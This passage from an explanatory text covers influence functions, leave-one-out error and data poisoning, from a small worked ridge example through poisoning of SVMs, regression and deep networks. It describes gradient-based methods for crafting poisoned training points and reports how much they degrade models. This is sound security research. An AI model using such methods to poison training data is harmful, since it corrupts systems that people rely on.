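Rearranging gives the formula. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) uses the same argument for kernels. *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) points out that 1 − hᵢᵢ equals λ times the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹, so a single matrix inversion gives the leave-one-out error for every training point.

Consider three training points with one feature, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5), the linear kernel K(x, x′) = xx′ and λ = 6. The model is f(x) = wx, with

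w = Σᵢxᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢxᵢ² + λ) = 20/20 = 1.

| Training point | Error | Leverage | Error after removal | w after removal | Sensitivity of f(4) to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (3, 5) | 2 | 0.45 | 3.64 | 0.455 | 0.6 |

The model fits the first two points exactly, so removing either of them leaves it unchanged, but changing either label would alter it. An attacker who can change every label by 0.1 can change the prediction at 4 by 0.12.

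With a Gaussian kernel, a training point far from all the others has a leverage of 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1 this is 0.91, and removing the point makes the error at that point 11 times as large. But its label has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere, so a poisoned label does only local damage when the kernel is narrow.

### Differentiating the optimality condition

Other learners rarely have a closed-form solution, but many of them minimise a smooth objective, and at the minimum its gradient is zero. Let R(θ, t) be the training objective, where θ contains the parameters and t is any number that an attacker might change, such as a label, a pixel of a training image or the weight of a training point. The fitted parameters θ(t) satisfy

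∇_θR(θ(t), t) = 0.

This has to remain true as t changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to t is also zero:

H · dθ/dt + ∂ₜ∇_θR = 0, and therefore dθ/dt = −H⁻¹ ∂ₜ∇_θR.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective with respect to the parameters. This technique is implicit differentiation. If t is extra weight on training point i, then ∂ₜ∇_θR is the gradient ∇ℓᵢ of that point's loss, and the result is the influence function,

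−H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Removing the point reduces its weight by 1, so the estimated change in the parameters is +H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. To estimate the effect on a test loss, an analyst multiplies this change by the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters.

For the point (3, 5) in the example, H = 2 × 20 = 40 and ∇ℓ = −2 × 2 × 3 = −12, so the influence function predicts that removing the point lowers w by 0.3. The actual decrease is 0.545. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the original objective, and removing the point reduces that curvature from 40 to 22. Dividing 12 by 22 gives the true change, as does dividing the influence estimate by 1 − hᵢᵢ = 0.55.

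The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Louis Jaeckel introduced it in 1972 as the infinitesimal jackknife, Frank Hampel developed the influence function in 1974, and Dennis Cook used related measures from 1977 to find observations that dominate a regression. Later statisticians mostly worked with small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to modern machine learning. Inverting H takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters, so they instead solved one linear system per test point, using an iterative method that only multiplies H by vectors. The inner product of the solution with each training point's gradient then gives that point's influence on the test point.

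The factor H⁻¹ makes influence different from similarity. It is large in directions in which the other training data hardly vary and so barely constrain the model, which means a point can change the model a great deal along them. Tanay and Griffin found that a decision boundary can tilt towards the data along these same directions.

### Placing a harmful training point

Attack designers used the same derivative before Koh and Liang did. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered an attacker who adds one training point with a fixed label and chooses its position to maximize the retrained SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set.

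An SVM's optimality conditions divide the training points into three groups. Points beyond the margin have zero weight, points that violate it have the maximum weight C, and points exactly on it have weights in between. If the attacker moves the added point slightly, the points on the margin must stay on it and the signed weights must still sum to zero. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system for the changes in the weights and in the constant b. The attacker solves this system to get the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the added point's position. The training points appear only through kernel values, so the method also works for nonlinear kernels. It always produces a real input, not just a point in feature space.

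The derivation requires every training point to stay in its group. There is no simple rule for how far the added point can move before one of them changes group, so Biggio and colleagues took small steps of fixed length and refitted the SVM after each one. They began with a copy of a point from the class under attack, with its label flipped. The attack stalls if the added point ends up beyond the margin on its own side, because its weight and the gradient are then both zero. Small moves then have no effect, although larger ones could do harm. A similar problem arises in evasion attacks when the score is flat.

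They tested the attack on linear SVMs that distinguished sevens from ones, nines from eights and fours from zeros, each trained on 100 MNIST images. In their example runs, adding one image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping the label alone did. The attack made the added image look more like the digit its label named. For instance, it straightened the lower part of a seven labelled as a one. However, one image was about 1% of the training data, results varied considerably between runs, and the attacker knew the whole training set. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* presents this as a worst case and suggests that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. It adds that classifiers retrained on data gathered during use are natural targets.

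Koh and Liang, who call the two attacks mathematically equivalent, made almost invisible changes to existing training images. They applied PGD to a training image, using the gradient of the test loss with respect to that image and retraining the model after every step. The model distinguished dogs from fish and had 1,800 training images. Changing one of them flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, so the 57% is not the effect of a single altered image on the whole test set.

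Two details of the setup limit the result's relevance to security. The target was Inception, a large network, but only its last layer was trained on the dog and fish images, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. The perturbations were also smaller than one brightness level and disappear when the image is rounded to the usual 8 bits per colour, so an attacker would have to supply unrounded pixel values.

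### Poisoning regression

Evading a linear model has a closed-form solution, but poisoning one generally does not, even with a single feature. If the attacker moves the third training point in the example to x₃ and keeps its label of 5, the fitted weight is

w = (5 + 5x₃)/(11 + x₃²).

At x₃ = 3 the slope is −0.05, which matches the implicit formula. An attacker who wants to minimize w and follows this slope will keep raising x₃, and w will approach zero without ever becoming negative. The best position is x₃ = −4.46, where w is −0.56. To get there, the attacker has to lower x₃ past a point where w is slightly higher than at the start.

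Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, look for the globally optimal attack rather than a local optimum. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with fixed labels and chooses their features to maximise the loss on the original training data. The defender's ridge penalty makes the fitted model unique, so the zero-gradient condition fully determines it. Costa and colleagues rewrite the logistic function as a convex inequality, which leaves products of two unknowns as the only nonconvex part of the problem. With bounds on those unknowns, a solver can calculate how much damage any attack could do.

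On eight datasets, the new formulation gave much better upper bounds than a direct one within the same time limit, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was the best possible. Attacks found by local optimisation still worsened predictions on most of the datasets. As with evasion, a failed gradient attack does not prove that a model is safe. Costa and colleagues reported a similar limit in 2025 for ridge regression with categorical features, where they could solve only toy examples to proven optimality.

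Small changes to training labels can greatly increase a regression model's error. In a test in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), an attacker with access to every training point changed the labels of 100 training points by a total of at most 3% of the length of the label vector. This more than doubled the model's validation error, averaged over five instances.

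### Single points, groups and support vectors

Influence functions are most reliable when the change to the data is small and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST training images, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of removing single points and retraining.

The influence estimates were much less accurate for a linear SVM. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero on both and doesn't show how close a point is to the kink. The formula therefore overestimated the effect of removing support vectors. Replacing the hinge with a very close smooth approximation, only for the influence calculation, raised the correlation with actual retraining to 0.95.

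The effect of removing a group is harder to estimate than that of removing a single point because the individual effects do not add up. Suppose the example contains two copies of (3, 5), so that w is 1.207. Removing one copy lowers w by 0.207, but removing both lowers it by 0.752, because the second copy no longer makes up for the loss of the first. Adding the two influence estimates gives only 0.285. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining.

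Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from logistic regression models on five datasets. Influence estimates of the effect usually had the right sign but were often much too small. They still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. An attacker or auditor can therefore use influence to find the groups with the largest effects, but not to predict the size of those effects. Koh and colleagues show that accurate ranking is not guaranteed and depends on properties of the data.

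A more accurate estimate takes one Newton step, which replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact for squared error, as in the three-point example, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper correction, which takes the Newton step for each point separately and adds up the results. For logistic regression this means dividing each influence by 1 − hᵢ, with the leverage

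hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability. In tests on image, text and audio data, with 0.1% to 5% of the training points removed, the rescaled estimates were close to the true effects, while ordinary influence functions were usually too low. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters for its number of training points and little regularisation. The correction does not capture interactions: for the two copies of (3, 5) it gives 0.414, which is better than 0.285 but still well short of 0.752.

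Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image with the wrong label to the training set of a classifier for trucks and cars. The ordinary influence function underestimated how much this image changed the prediction, so a defender who screens training data by influence could overlook it. The rescaled version's estimate was much closer.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, later explained the difference in theory. Earlier guarantees required strong convexity everywhere, whereas theirs requires it only near the Newton step. For logistic regression with n training points, d independent Gaussian features and k randomly removed points, where k and d are both much smaller than √n, the Newton step's error is of the order

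kd/n²,

up to logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the influence function is larger by a factor of about (k + d)/√(kd). For one removed point and 100 features, this factor is about 10. Both errors shrink quickly as the training set grows, which fits the good results for single points on MNIST.

Speed is the main reason to accept the approximation. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) computed influences for a model of exoplanet spectra in 75 seconds, compared with an estimated 24 hours for retraining without each point in turn. But the trained part of that model is a ridge regression, so dividing each residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ would give exact leave-one-out errors with little extra computation.

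### Deep networks

The formula −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption usually fails for neural networks, because their losses are often flat or curve downwards in some directions and training normally stops before it converges. Adding a constant to the diagonal of H makes the inverse usable but changes what the estimate measures.

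*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured the consequences on a network small enough for H to be computed exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The benchmark is also uncertain, because retraining a network can lead to a different solution for reasons unrelated to the missing point. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) therefore re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

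Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dropped the optimality condition. They fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data, treated training as a sequence of updates, and applied the chain rule backwards through all of them. This gives the exact derivative of the final model's output with respect to the weight of every training example, whether or not training has converged. When they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97.

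Part of this gap comes from the test, which scores predictions of one particular training run, whereas earlier methods predict an average over random runs. But the high correlations show that a first-order approximation can work for deep networks, so the approximations to H⁻¹ probably caused much of the earlier failure. The method requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that the validity of the estimates depends on how the model was trained. One derivative predicts how removing any subset of the data changes one output, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, but each further output needs its own derivative.

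Researchers still use approximations that need less computation for language models, with mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether three influence methods identified those sentences as the source of what the model had learned. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the method and model size.

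Exact derivatives through training also make poisoning attacks on deep networks much stronger. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an attacker used projected sign steps, as in PGD, to change 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints. The attack was computed on a network modified to make its training smooth, but the same poisoned examples also reduced the accuracy of a standard version from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attacker could change the images and their labels freely within the valid range, so the result does not show that barely visible changes would do comparable damage.
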